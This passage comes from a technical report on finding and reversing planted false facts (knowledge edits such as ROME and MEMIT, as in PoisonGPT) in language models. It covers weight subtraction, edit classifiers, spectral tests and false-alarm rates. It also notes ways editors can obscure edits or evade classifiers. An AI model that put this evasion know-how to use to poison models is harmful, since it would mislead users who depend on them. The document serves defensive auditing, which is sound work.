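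The method also works with a poor estimate of C. For MEMIT edits to Llama 3, estimating C from 100 text samples gave about the same recall as using the usual 100,000, whether the samples came from Wikipedia or other collections. One likely reason is that the inspector only multiplies by C, whereas the editor had to invert it.

Sun and colleagues applied up to ten successive batches of 100 edits and still recovered 94 to 100 percent of the edited subjects by analysing only the total difference from the base model.

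The outputs-only method puts each candidate name into the stock sentence and measures how much the two models' next-token predictions differ. It works less well for large batches, where many edits affect the outputs at once. With 100 AlphaEdit edits, it found only 43 to 55 percent of the subjects in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but with single ROME edits it failed in only one of 30 runs. An inspector looking for one planted fact may therefore need only the two models' outputs and a good list of names.

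Two problems commonly caused KSTER to rank the true prompt low. Sometimes the edit also affected related prompts. After an edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the true prompt ranked 17th, behind other prompts about locations, such as the one asking for the band's headquarters. In other cases the edit conflicted with the statistics in C, and the model became less certain of its answer rather than more. Entropy then rose, and the true prompt dropped to between 700th and 1,000th place.

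### When the candidate list is wrong

KSTER depends on knowing the editing method, which is easy because there are only a few common ones to try. It is harder to ensure that the lists include the true prompt and, above all, the true subject. KSTER always returns N names, so if the true subject is missing from the list, they are all wrong, and only an unusually low score would give the inspector reason to doubt them.

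The subject in PoisonGPT's edit request was "first man who landed on the moon", which would not appear on a list of names. An inspector would have to search descriptions as well, and there are far more of those. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can obscure the fingerprint in ΔW, so a failed search does not prove that a suspected subject was not edited. The inspector can still reverse the edit by subtraction in both cases.

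### When the model has changed since the edit

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's isolates the edit only if the edit was the last change to the weights. Models on public hubs have often been trained further, merged or compressed.

If the suspect model was also fine-tuned, its difference from the base combines the edit with the fine-tuning changes. This combined difference usually has full rank and spans many layers, so its rank and location no longer identify the edit. Subtracting it would still remove the planted fact, but would also remove everything the model learned in fine-tuning.

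The edit may still be visible among the largest singular components. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) model a fine-tuning difference as a few strong components plus many weak ones that resemble random noise. For a square matrix, they keep only the components whose singular value is more than about 2.86 times the median. An inspector could apply the same cutoff, multiply what remains by C and score candidate subjects as before. However, fine-tuning also produces strong components, and Abro and Tahir used the cutoff to repair damaged abilities, not to find edits. Whether a planted fact would stand out depends on how strong the edit was and how much training followed.

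**Merging** is less of a problem if the publisher only averages the edited model with its base. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives equations showing that averaging multiplies the difference between the two models' weights by a constant. This doesn't change the rank or the direction of the rows, so KSTER's subject scores stay the same. An optional step in that method keeps only the largest entries of the difference, which disturbs the rank in the same way as RECT. Merging with a third model also adds that model's difference from the base.

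**Quantisation** rounds the weights throughout the model, so subtracting the base weights gives nonzero differences even in layers the editor never touched. If the publisher recorded the settings, the inspector can quantise the base model the same way before comparing.

The planted fact can survive this rounding even though the clean difference does not. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) combined MEMIT edits to Llama-3 8B, made in batches of 50 facts from zsRE, with two quantisation methods, AWQ and GPTQ. At 4 bits per weight, edit success was about 0.93 out of 1 with AWQ and 0.84 with GPTQ in the better order of editing and quantising. The other order lowered it by at most 0.03. The steepest losses came between 4 and 2 bits. The experiments did not include ROME, but the results suggest that a typical 4-bit download could still contain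 the false answer.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model removes facts planted in it. They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then trained the models on unrelated questions that required common sense or several steps of reasoning. The tests covered 254 combinations of model, editing method, dataset, number of edits and type of training.

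Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits. On zsRE, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits by an average of 38 percent of its earlier value, while LoRA and its variant DoRA reduced it by 29 to 30 percent. The reductions varied widely between models. With 100 MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 86 to 23 percent in Llama 2 but only from 99 to 98 percent in GPT-J.

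AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, LoRA fine-tuning reduced the edits' success rate from 93 to 50 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training can easily overwrite AlphaEdit's changes because they lie in directions that existing knowledge barely uses.

CounterFact edits appeared more durable than zsRE edits, partly because the experiment scored them more leniently. A zsRE edit counts as successful only if the model produces the new answer, whereas a CounterFact edit needs only to make the new answer more probable than the old one. In GPT-J, all 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact still passed this test after full fine-tuning.

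Cheng and colleagues also tried training only some of the layers. In Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, success was 96 percent before training and 98 percent after training all layers. It fell to 66 percent when they trained only the edited layers and to 72 percent when they trained only the other layers. They conclude that selective training removes edits more effectively. However, training only the edited layers also lowered the score on the new task from 82 to 65 percent.

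Two results call for caution about this conclusion. First, the unedited model already preferred the "edited" answer in 20 percent of cases, so the drop from 96 to 66 percent removed only about two fifths of the edit's effect. Second, in the main experiments, training all layers of the same model with the same method, dataset and number of edits reduced success from 100 percent to between 48 and 66 percent, so the advantage of selective training may depend on the training settings.

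Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the original answer. When prompted for the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, the base model output Paris, the edited model output Philadelphia, and the edited model output London after fine-tuning. Edits tended to survive fine-tuning when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and to disappear when it was rarer.

Fine-tuning is thus an unreliable way to remove a planted fact, and it also destroys the clean difference from the base model that would have exposed the edit. Its effect on a single ROME edit is less certain, because Cheng and colleagues did not test ROME and always edited at least 100 facts.

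### Recovering a base model that nobody published

If the base model is unavailable, it may be possible to reconstruct its weights from several of its descendants. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) did this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* with Spectral DeTuning, a method that works on models that different people have fine-tuned from the same base with LoRA.

Each descendant's matrix equals the unknown base matrix W plus its own low-rank change Mᵢ. The method looks for one shared W and a set of low-rank changes that together reproduce all the descendants as closely as possible:

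1. Take the average of the descendants' matrices as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each descendant and keep only the largest singular components of the result. This gives an estimate of each Mᵢ.
3. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its descendant, and average what remains to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the guess stops improving.

The method requires neither training data nor running the model. It does require the rank of each change, which the inspector can work out by subtracting the descendants from one another. Subtracting two descendants cancels the base and leaves a difference whose rank is at most the sum of the two changes' ranks. This approach gave the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations tested.

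Horwitz and colleagues recovered Mistral-7B from 12 descendants, each with rank-64 changes to 128 matrices. The typical mean squared error per weight was below 10⁻¹⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁹ for using one of the descendants as the base. Eight descendants were enough when the models had also been further trained on human preferences, and five were enough for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

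Comparing descendants is useful even without the full reconstruction. Layers that nobody changed are identical in all of them, and a model with a different origin stands out. When Horwitz and colleagues added a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group based on version 1.5, its difference from every other model had full rank.

The same algebra should apply to ROME edits. Suppose three people each make a different rank-one edit to the same matrix of the same base model. Subtracting the second edited matrix from the first leaves a rank-two matrix whose rows are combinations of the two edits' row vectors. Subtracting the third from the first gives another such matrix. Normally, the only row and column directions these two differences share are those of the first edit. This determines the first edit except for its size, and only the correct size gives a base matrix that differs from the other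 two edited matrices by rank one. In exact arithmetic, three edited models would therefore be enough to recover the first edit and hence the base matrix.

No published work appears to have tested this method on fact edits. Horwitz and colleagues used only LoRA models, and they describe recovery from fully fine-tuned descendants as probably the hardest case. The method also recovers whatever the descendants have in common, so if someone planted the false fact before the other models branched off, the reconstructed base will contain it too.

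## Classifying facts as edited from hidden states and output probabilities

An inspector can still test a suspect model one fact at a time when there is no base model to subtract, or when later fine-tuning has blurred the difference between the two models' weights. An edited answer may look like an ordinary mistake, but the model usually gives it an unusually high probability, and the hidden states differ from those behind unedited answers. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise these differences, a task they called DEED (detecting knowledge edits).

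### The DEED task

The inspector has an edited model and a list of facts, each with a prompt, and the classifier labels each fact as edited or unedited. It cannot detect edits to facts that are not on the list. It must be trained on examples of both edited and unedited facts. An inspector who knows none of the edits can make some in another copy of the model, or in a closely related model, and train the classifier on those.

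For each fact, the classifier receives a hidden state and the model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The hidden state is the vector that the last layer produces at the last token of the prompt, where the model has combined information about the subject and the relation. The prompts rephrase the ones used for editing, because an inspector would not know the editor's exact wording.

The classifier is AdaBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Each tree classifies examples by comparing their features with thresholds. AdaBoost trains the trees one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples the previous tree got wrong. The final label is a vote in which more accurate trees count for more.

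Youssef and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with facts from zsRE and CounterFact, using ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. MALMEN is a successor to MEND that combines the weight changes for many facts by solving a least-squares problem. Each of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and editing method started with 1,000 edits. ROME and MEND made them one at a time, while MEMIT and MALMEN made them all at once. Youssef and colleagues kept only the successful edits, in which the new object was the model's top prediction for a rephrased prompt. This left between 127 and 878 edits per combination. To treat all the combinations alike, they trained every classifier on 126 examples, 63 edited and 63 unedited, and tested it on equal numbers of the remaining facts.

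### Why edited facts stand out

ROME searches for a value that makes the new object probable, and the edited model gives that object a much higher probability than it gives most facts it learned in training. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured the effect on 1,000 facts. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original object an average probability of 0.045. The edited object's average probability was 0.87 after ROME edits and 0.61 after MEMIT edits. They attribute the rise to the attention blocks in later layers, which respond too strongly to the edited matrix's output.

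The same measurement on the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 gave a much less clear result. ROME raised the average probability about eightfold, but only from 0.00002 to 0.0002. Probabilities varied so widely between facts that this increase was a third of a standard deviation, compared with almost four in GPT-2 XL. Since the unedited model assigned almost no probability even to the original objects, these figures are weak evidence of how visible an edit to Llama would be. The DEED experiments used only the two older models.

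A DEED classifier must determine whether a probability is suspiciously high using only the edited model, whereas KSTER compares the edited model's confidence with that of its base model.

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the edited object also becomes more probable as an answer to other questions about the same subject. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model is asked when Microsoft was founded, a question to which Steve Jobs cannot be the answer. On such questions, the average probability of the edited object in GPT-J rose from 0.6 percent to 54 percent after ROME edits, and to 33 percent after MEMIT edits. After ROME edits, the correct answer was more probable than the edited object in only 7 percent of cases, down from 80 percent.

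An inspector could use this without training a classifier. If a model gives the same name when asked for a company's founding date, its headquarters and its main product, someone may have edited a fact about that company. The inspector would need a list of subjects but would not have to guess which relation was edited. However, a careful editor can weaken the signal. When Zhang and colleagues added constraints that made the model use the new fact more like one stated in the prompt, the 54 percent fell to 10 percent.

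High confidence does not prove that anyone edited the weights. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes using only the ten highest next-token probabilities to detect false facts inserted through the prompt. An inspector who can only query a hosted model might therefore mistake a hidden instruction in its prompt for a weight edit.

### How well the classifier works

The table gives DEED results as F1 scores, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged facts that are edited, and recall, the share of edited facts that the classifier flags, so it is high only if both are. The last two columns give the range over both models and both datasets when the classifier had only one of its two sets of features.

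| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | Hidden state only | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 | 86.0–96.8 | 89.2–96.4 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 65.3–80.2 | 67.5–86.7 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 | 52.5–60.4 | 73.0–81.9 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 48.5–62.6 | 65.2–74.0 |
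| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 46.2–49.6 | 46.3–50.6 |

The control used the same kinds of facts but took the features from an unedited model. Its scores were close to chance, which is good evidence that the classifier responds to the edits themselves rather than to some difference between the two groups of facts.

ROME edits are the easiest to detect. A classifier using only output probabilities reached an F1 of 94.5 on GPT-J and zsRE with ten training examples, and 300 examples raised it only to 96.2.

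Several of the F1 scores for MEND and MALMEN in the table are lower than a classifier would get by labeling every fact as edited. On a balanced test, that classifier has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, which gives an F1 of 66.7. MEND's better scores with probabilities alone also include many false positives. On CounterFact, the classifier caught more than 90 percent of the MEND edits, but its precision implies that it also flagged more than half of the unedited facts. MEND raises the probabilities of unedited facts too, so a high probability is much weaker evidence that a fact was edited.

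The best layer to read the hidden state from comes before the last one. In a separate test with a simpler classifier, Youssef and colleagues found that edited and unedited facts became distinguishable at the edited layer or shortly after it, and that the difference shrank slightly at the end of the network. Using the second-to-last layer of GPT-J instead of the last raised F1 on CounterFact from 85 to 90 for ROME and from 67 to 72 for MEMIT.

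An inspector without access to the weights can still use the output probabilities. Cutting the list of probabilities from 1,000 to ten changed F1 by at most 1.5 points for ROME edits, but lowered it by up to 9.4 points for MALMEN. Some commercial services return enough probabilities for this. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) surveyed their interfaces and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek provided the top 20, Grok provided eight and Claude provided none.

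### Unedited facts that resemble edits

The choice of unedited facts strongly affects a classifier's test results. The main experiment kept only edited facts for which the model's top prediction was the new object. If the model could not correctly complete many of the unedited facts, part of the classifier's task was to tell confident predictions from uncertain ones.

Youssef and colleagues made the classification harder by pairing each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same object. For example, they might pair the edited fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin with the unedited fact that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, F1 fell from 88.7 to 71.3 on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 on CounterFact.

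On zsRE, the classifier still detected 91 percent of the edits, so the loss came entirely from false alarms. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 64 percent of unedited facts, up from about 13 percent. Youssef and colleagues did not repeat this test with ROME. An audit would probably include many facts that the model reliably gets right, so its false-alarm rate could be closer to 64 percent than to 13 percent.

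### Transfer to other models and datasets

An inspector who trains the classifier on edits to one model needs it to work on others. Youssef and colleagues trained classifiers on edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, then tested them on edits to versions of the same models that other developers had instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). F1 scores were 91.1 to 95.0 for ROME, 71.4 to 79.4 for MEMIT, and 69.6 to 75.9 for MALMEN, about the same as when the classifiers were tested on the models they were trained on.

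This helps when subtraction cannot isolate the edit. But the test covered only edits made to the tuned version, and an edit weakened by later tuning might be harder to detect.

The hidden state matters more when the classifier is moved from the original model to an instruction-tuned one. Using output probabilities alone, the classifier reached an F1 of only 73.4 for ROME edits from zsRE in the tuned GPT-2 XL, and it flagged about half of the unedited facts as edited. Instruction tuning had apparently shifted the model's overall confidence, so a threshold that worked for the original model no longer worked.

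In a harder test, both the model and the dataset changed between training and testing. ROME edits remained detectable, with F1 between 82.7 and 90.8, and F1 for MEMIT edits was between 70.4 and 76.8. For MALMEN, classifiers trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact failed, with an F1 of 25.9 on the GPT-J pair and 6.8 on the GPT-2 XL pair. If the test was balanced like the others, an F1 of 6.8 means the classifier caught at most 7 percent of the edits. Youssef and colleagues suggest that MALMEN's changes are subtle and specific to each dataset.

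### The base-rate problem

These tests contain equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. The same classifier is far less useful on a model like PoisonGPT, which contains one edited fact among all those an inspector might check.

For ROME edits to GPT-J from CounterFact, precision was 91.2 percent and recall 90.2 percent. The paper does not report a false-alarm rate, but one follows from these figures. Suppose the test has 100 edited and 100 unedited facts. The classifier flags 90.2 of the edited ones. If these are 91.2 percent of everything it flags, another 8.7 flags must fall on the 100 unedited facts:

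false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.902 × 0.088 / 0.912 ≈ 0.087.

Suppose that an inspector checks 10,000 facts, of which one is edited. By this calculation, the classifier would raise about 870 false alarms and have a 90 percent chance of flagging the edited fact. The probability that any flagged fact is the edited one would be about 0.1 percent.

Even the best result in the table, for ROME edits to GPT-J from zsRE, implies about 140 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be around 1 in 10,000. An inspector could try to reach that rate by flagging only the facts that the classifier scores highest, but would then miss more edits. The published test included 774 unedited CounterFact facts, which is too few to confirm such a low rate. Even if none of them had set off a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as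 about 40 in 10,000.

A fact that the model knows well is likely to have a high probability in every wording, so asking about it in several ways would tend to produce the same false alarms. Requiring all three rephrasings of a fact to be flagged would therefore probably leave more than the seven or so false alarms expected if the errors were independent.

False alarms are less of a problem when the list is short or many of its facts have been edited. If one of 20 suspect facts has been edited, the inspector should expect fewer than two false alarms. If someone had used MEMIT to change 1,000 of the 10,000 facts, the CounterFact results for GPT-J imply about 770 correct flags and 1,800 false ones, so nearly 30 percent of the flags would be correct.

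When an inspector is looking for a single edit in a long list of facts, the classifier works best as a filter before fact-checking. It would cut the list from 10,000 facts to about 870, and the inspector could then compare the model's answers with a reliable source. Many of the false alarms would probably be well-known facts that the model answers correctly, which the inspector could dismiss quickly. This would leave the wrong answers given with high confidence, which are far fewer than all the model's mistakes.

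### Identifying the type of edit

An edit may be a legitimate correction, so a user who knows only that a fact was edited cannot tell whether to worry about it. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to sort facts into six classes: misinformation, bias, offensive content, harmful advice, benign factual updates and no edit. Their dataset, KETIBench, has 1,157 edited and 275 unedited items, and they used 70 percent of these for training.

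The experiments used three editing methods on GPT-2 XL and three larger models from the Llama and Qwen families. FT-M fine-tunes part of one layer, GRACE stores the new answers in a separate lookup table, and UnKE retrains one layer to hold longer passages of text. None of these makes a rank-one edit, so the results do not transfer directly to ROME.

Li and colleagues compared eight classifiers. Five used the hidden state from the last layer. The other three processed the question and the model's answer with BERT, a smaller language model, and two of these also used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Average F1 was 0.745 out of 1. Logistic regression, the best of those using hidden states, scored 0.77 to 0.85, whereas AdaBoost scored 0.50 to 0.65. The highest score was 0.86, from a BERT classifier that also used token probabilities.

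It is less certain that these classifiers detect edits. The BERT version given only the text scored between 0.72 and 0.82, almost as high as the versions given probabilities. A successful harmful edit makes the model produce harmful text, and a classifier can recognise the type of harm from that text, as a content filter would.

UnKE hardly worked on Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL, which gave the intended answer about 2 percent and 1 percent of the time, roughly as often as before editing. Logistic regression still scored 0.82 and 0.81 on these failed edits. Li and colleagues conclude that even failed edits leave traces that reveal the editor's intention. Another explanation is that the hidden state reflects the question's topic, and a question about tax fraud suggests a different class from one about a politician's job. Training the same classifiers on an unedited model's responses, as in the DEED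 control, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The classifiers also performed badly on unedited models. The published averages for this test are too low because they include classes with no examples in it. By a corrected estimate, the classifiers recognised less than 30 percent of the unedited models' responses as unedited in 20 of 24 combinations of model, editing method and classifier. Someone who used them to screen downloaded models would therefore get false alarms on most of the questions put to an unedited model.

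### Unknown editing methods and missing lists

The DEED experiments assume that the inspector knows which editing method to train for. To test classifiers without this knowledge, Li and colleagues trained them on edits from one method and tested them on edits from another. In 111 of 144 comparisons, the classifiers kept more than 60 percent of their usual score. The researchers call this promising, but some transfers failed almost completely. On Llama 3.1, a BERT classifier trained on FT-M edits scored only 0.075 on GRACE edits. Transfer is also easier if the classifiers rely partly on the text of the questions, which is the same whichever method made the edits.

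*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later trained a classifier like DEED's on GPT-2 XL and detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. However, it reports that such classifiers need training for each method and do not generalise well to new ones. An inspector could train one classifier for each common method and run them all, but each would add false alarms.

Someone who wants to avoid detection can also plant a fact by a different method. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of generated documents that treated a false claim as true. They then trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to separate false statements from true ones, including true statements implanted in the same way. The classifiers identified most of the false facts, including blatant ones such as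 a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but missed the most plausible ones. They missed every false event dated after the end of the model's training data and three of five conceivable but false earlier events. This fine-tuning takes far more work than a ROME edit and does not produce a rank-one change, but the results suggest that classifiers trained on hidden states may miss a believable false claim planted with enough effort.

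In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that detection has limited practical value because it requires training examples and a list of facts to test. Their later work, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, removes the need for the list by inferring the edited object from the edited weights, without a prompt.

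## Finding the edited layer without the base model

An inspector needs to know which matrix the editor changed before reading the edit from the weights or removing it. If the base model is available, the inspector can find the matrix by subtracting the base weights from the edited ones. Otherwise, the inspector must pick it out from dozens of similar matrices without knowing their original values.

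The rank of the edited matrix W′ does not normally reveal the edit. ΔW has rank one, but W′ is the sum of ΔW and a trained matrix that normally already has the highest rank its shape allows. In GPT-2 XL, an MLP output matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so its rank is normally 1,600 both before and after an edit. The edit in the three-by-three example lowered the rank from three to two, but that was a coincidence caused by the example's round numbers. The inspector has to look for another irregularity, such as an unusually large singular value or columns that are unusually similar.

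### When a rank-one addition becomes visible

Random matrix theory gives an exact answer for an idealised case where the original matrix is pure noise. Suppose the matrix has n rows and m columns, with n ≤ m, and its entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Let c = n/m. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between 1 − √c and 1 + √c, a range called the bulk.

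Now add a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ, known as a spike, where u and v are vectors of length one and θ is the spike's size. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that the spike affects the largest singular value only if θ exceeds c^(1/4). Below that threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, 1 + √c. Above it, one singular value leaves the bulk and settles at

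√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ.

For a matrix of GPT-2 XL's shape, c is 0.25. The bulk then runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and the threshold is about 0.71. A spike of size 2 produces a singular value of √(5 × 4.25) / 2, or about 2.30, which is far outside the bulk.

The theorem also predicts how closely the directions of the largest component match those of the spike. The table gives this match as a cosine similarity, calculated from the published formulas for c = 0.25.

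| Spike size θ | Largest singular value | Match with output direction u | Match with input direction v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 4.16 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A spike can therefore be visible even if it is smaller than the largest singular value of the noise. With θ = 1, a spike only two thirds as large as the edge of the bulk still pushes a singular value out. Such a spike would be very hard to notice in the matrix as a whole, because a spike of size 2 adds only 4 to the sum of the squared noise entries, which is about 1,600.

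In a ROME edit, u is the direction of the residual and v is the direction of the row factor k∗ᵀC⁻¹, so an inspector who found a clear outlier would also have a good estimate of both directions.

### Outliers in unedited weights

These numbers are only a guide, because trained weights are not random noise. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise level of a real matrix from its median squared singular value and uses that to calculate the edge of the bulk. It describes this edge as approximate, because trained weights are not Gaussian and may have many more large singular values than noise would. It follows the usual interpretation in treating the components beyond the edge as structure learned in training.

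An unedited model therefore has outliers of its own. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that their number and size depend on the matrix's type and depth in the network. Query matrices, for example, had larger outliers than attention output matrices, and early blocks had fewer and smaller outliers than later blocks. An edit stands out only if it exceeds the outliers that training produced, and a difference between two layers may come from training alone.

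Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tested the theory on real language models. They used the general form of the theorem, which replaces the noise distribution with the matrix's measured singular values. From these they predicted how strong a LoRA update must be to create an "intruder dimension", a leading singular vector that is nearly at right angles to all the original ones. In 82 percent of 9,840 scans of individual matrices, the prediction was within a factor of two of the observed threshold.

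That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning every matrix the median threshold of its own fine-tune would have scored 83 percent. Better evidence is how well the theory separated matrices with intruders from those without, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real updates usually became visible at a somewhat lower strength than the theory predicted.

Whether an update produces an intruder depends on its direction as well as its size. When Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates concentrated in one random direction, intruders appeared at about the predicted strength. Updates of the same size along the matrix's largest existing components never produced any. An edit along one of those components would only enlarge it.

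ROME edits are much easier to see in some models than in others. *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*) compared the update matrix with each of the leading components of the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity with the largest component was 0.98, so that component is essentially the edit. In the noise model, a match this close would require a spike of about 2.6. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 with the largest component and 0.45 with the next.

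In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several components. Its similarity was 0.20 with the largest and 0.37 with the second largest, and these values varied widely between edits. The edit is apparently about as strong as the components Llama 3 learned in training, so singular value decomposition mixes them together.

Even in GPT-2 XL, an inspector can't identify the edited layer just by finding a matrix's largest component, because every matrix has one. The inspector also needs some sign that the component is abnormal.

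### Similarity between columns

Youssef and colleagues looked for such a sign in the average cosine similarity over all pairs of columns of W. Each column is the vector that one hidden unit of the MLP contributes to the output. In an unedited matrix, the columns point in so many different directions that the average is close to zero.

Every column of ΔW is a multiple of the residual, so an edit moves each column of W either in the direction of the residual or in the opposite direction, depending on the sign of the matching entry in the row factor. If most of these entries have the same sign, most columns move in the same direction and become more alike.

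The experiment used 31 relations from CounterFact, with 100 successful single edits for each. The table shows the similarity in the unedited matrix and the range of average similarities across the relations after editing.

| Model | Columns moved in the same direction | Unedited similarity | Edited similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | over 80% | 0.00009 | 0.006 to 0.018 |
| GPT-J | over 80% | 0.00019 | 0.0016 to 0.0053 |
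| Llama 3 | about 50% | about 0 | about 0 |

Editing increased the similarity by a factor of about 60 to 200 in GPT-2 XL and 8 to 27 in GPT-J. The edited matrices also stood out from the unedited matrices in the models' other layers, so an inspector without the base model can calculate the similarity for every layer and look for a value far above the rest.

The share of columns that move in the same direction explains why the test fails on Llama 3. Two columns that move the same way become more similar, and two that move in opposite ways become less similar. If a share p of the columns moves one way and the rest move the opposite way, all equally far, the net effect is proportional to (2p − 1)². This factor is 0.36 when p is 80 percent and zero when p is 50 percent, however strong the edit is.

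The difference between the models probably comes from the function between the MLP's two matrices. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, this function turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, so most entries of a key tend to have the same sign. Llama 3 instead multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the products can easily have either sign. Mistral and Qwen2.5 share Llama 3's design, so the test would probably fail on them too.

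Squaring each cosine before averaging would prevent the cancellation. But the average would mainly reflect how strongly a few singular components dominate the matrix, and in Llama 3 the edit does not stand out among those components.

The similarities averaged in the table also vary a lot between edits. For edits about twin cities in GPT-2 XL, the mean similarity was 0.018 and the standard deviation 0.017. In GPT-J, the unedited value was only about two standard deviations below the mean for most relations. Some edited layers may therefore be hard to distinguish from unedited ones, and the published averages do not show how many an inspector would miss.

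### Counting distinct outputs

The other test of Youssef and colleagues measures how stable the model's output is when they remove the largest singular components of a matrix, an operation they also use to undo edits. They had the model continue 100 random Wikipedia passages by five tokens each, first with the matrix intact, then with its largest component removed, then its two largest, and so on up to 15. This gives 16 continuations of each passage. The score is the average number of distinct continuations per passage, so it would be 1 if removing components never changed the output.

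In GPT-J, the average rose from 1.37 with the original weights to 2.46 with edited weights. In Llama 3, it rose from 1.36 to 1.84, less than half the increase in GPT-J. The test therefore detects some effect of editing in Llama 3, where column similarity shows none.

The passages had nothing to do with the edited facts, so the inspector does not need a list of facts that may have been edited. Unrelated text can reveal an edit because of bleedover. Removing the component that carries the edit also removes the small part of the residual that had leaked into other outputs, which is sometimes enough to change the next word.

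The main difficulty is that an inspector must know what score is normal for a layer to recognize that an edited layer's score is too high. The scores of 1.36 and 1.84 come from the same Llama 3 matrix before and after editing, but an inspector without the base model would see only the 1.84. The unedited scores of GPT-J and Llama 3 are almost identical, which suggests that a general standard might be possible, but one layer in each of two models is too little evidence to set one.

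The inspector could instead run the test on every layer and compare the scores. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, this would take about 48,000 five-token continuations, a small job for a modern graphics card. The comparison would work only if scores differ less among unedited layers than between an edited layer and an unedited one. The published averages are not enough to tell whether this is true.

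### Layers with thousands of edits

Repeatedly editing the same layers leaves a much cruder trace. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) measured the norm, or overall size, of the MLP output matrices in Llama 3 after 5,000 and 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8. In the edited layers, the norm grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. The matrices in the other layers stayed the same, so a plot of the norm by layer would show which layers had been edited.

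Every edit increased the norm, but the increase from a single edit can be too small to help an inspector find one planted fact. In the noise example, a spike of size 2 raises the norm only from 40 to 40.05.

### False alarms on ordinary fine-tunes

Youssef and colleagues compare edited models with unedited originals. Public hubs also host many fine-tuned models, so an inspector needs to know how often either test would mistake an ordinary fine-tune for an edited model. No later study appears to have measured this, but research on fine-tuning gives some idea of the risk.

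Whether an unfamiliar singular vector suggests an edit depends on how the publisher trained the model. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA adds new leading singular vectors, called intruders, to a matrix, while full fine-tuning makes small changes to the existing ones. After LoRA training with rank-256 updates, Xie and Alanwar found no intruders in OLMo-2, but found them in 8 to 17 percent of the layers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 and in 91 percent of Mistral's. An inspector who treated every intruder as an edit would wrongly flag nearly every layer of the Mistral model.

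Full fine-tuning is far less likely to cause this confusion. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, it spread the update over several hundred directions, the strongest of which typically reached less than 1 percent of the visibility threshold. An edit that plants a fact in a fully fine-tuned model should therefore be about as visible as it would be in the base model.

Column similarity may also produce false alarms. The gradient for an MLP output matrix is a sum of terms that each contain a key, and in GPT-type models most entries of a key probably share a sign. Ordinary training steps could therefore also move many columns in the same direction. The effect should be weaker than that of an edit, because the terms from different tokens point in different output directions and partly cancel, but experiments are needed to measure how much weaker.

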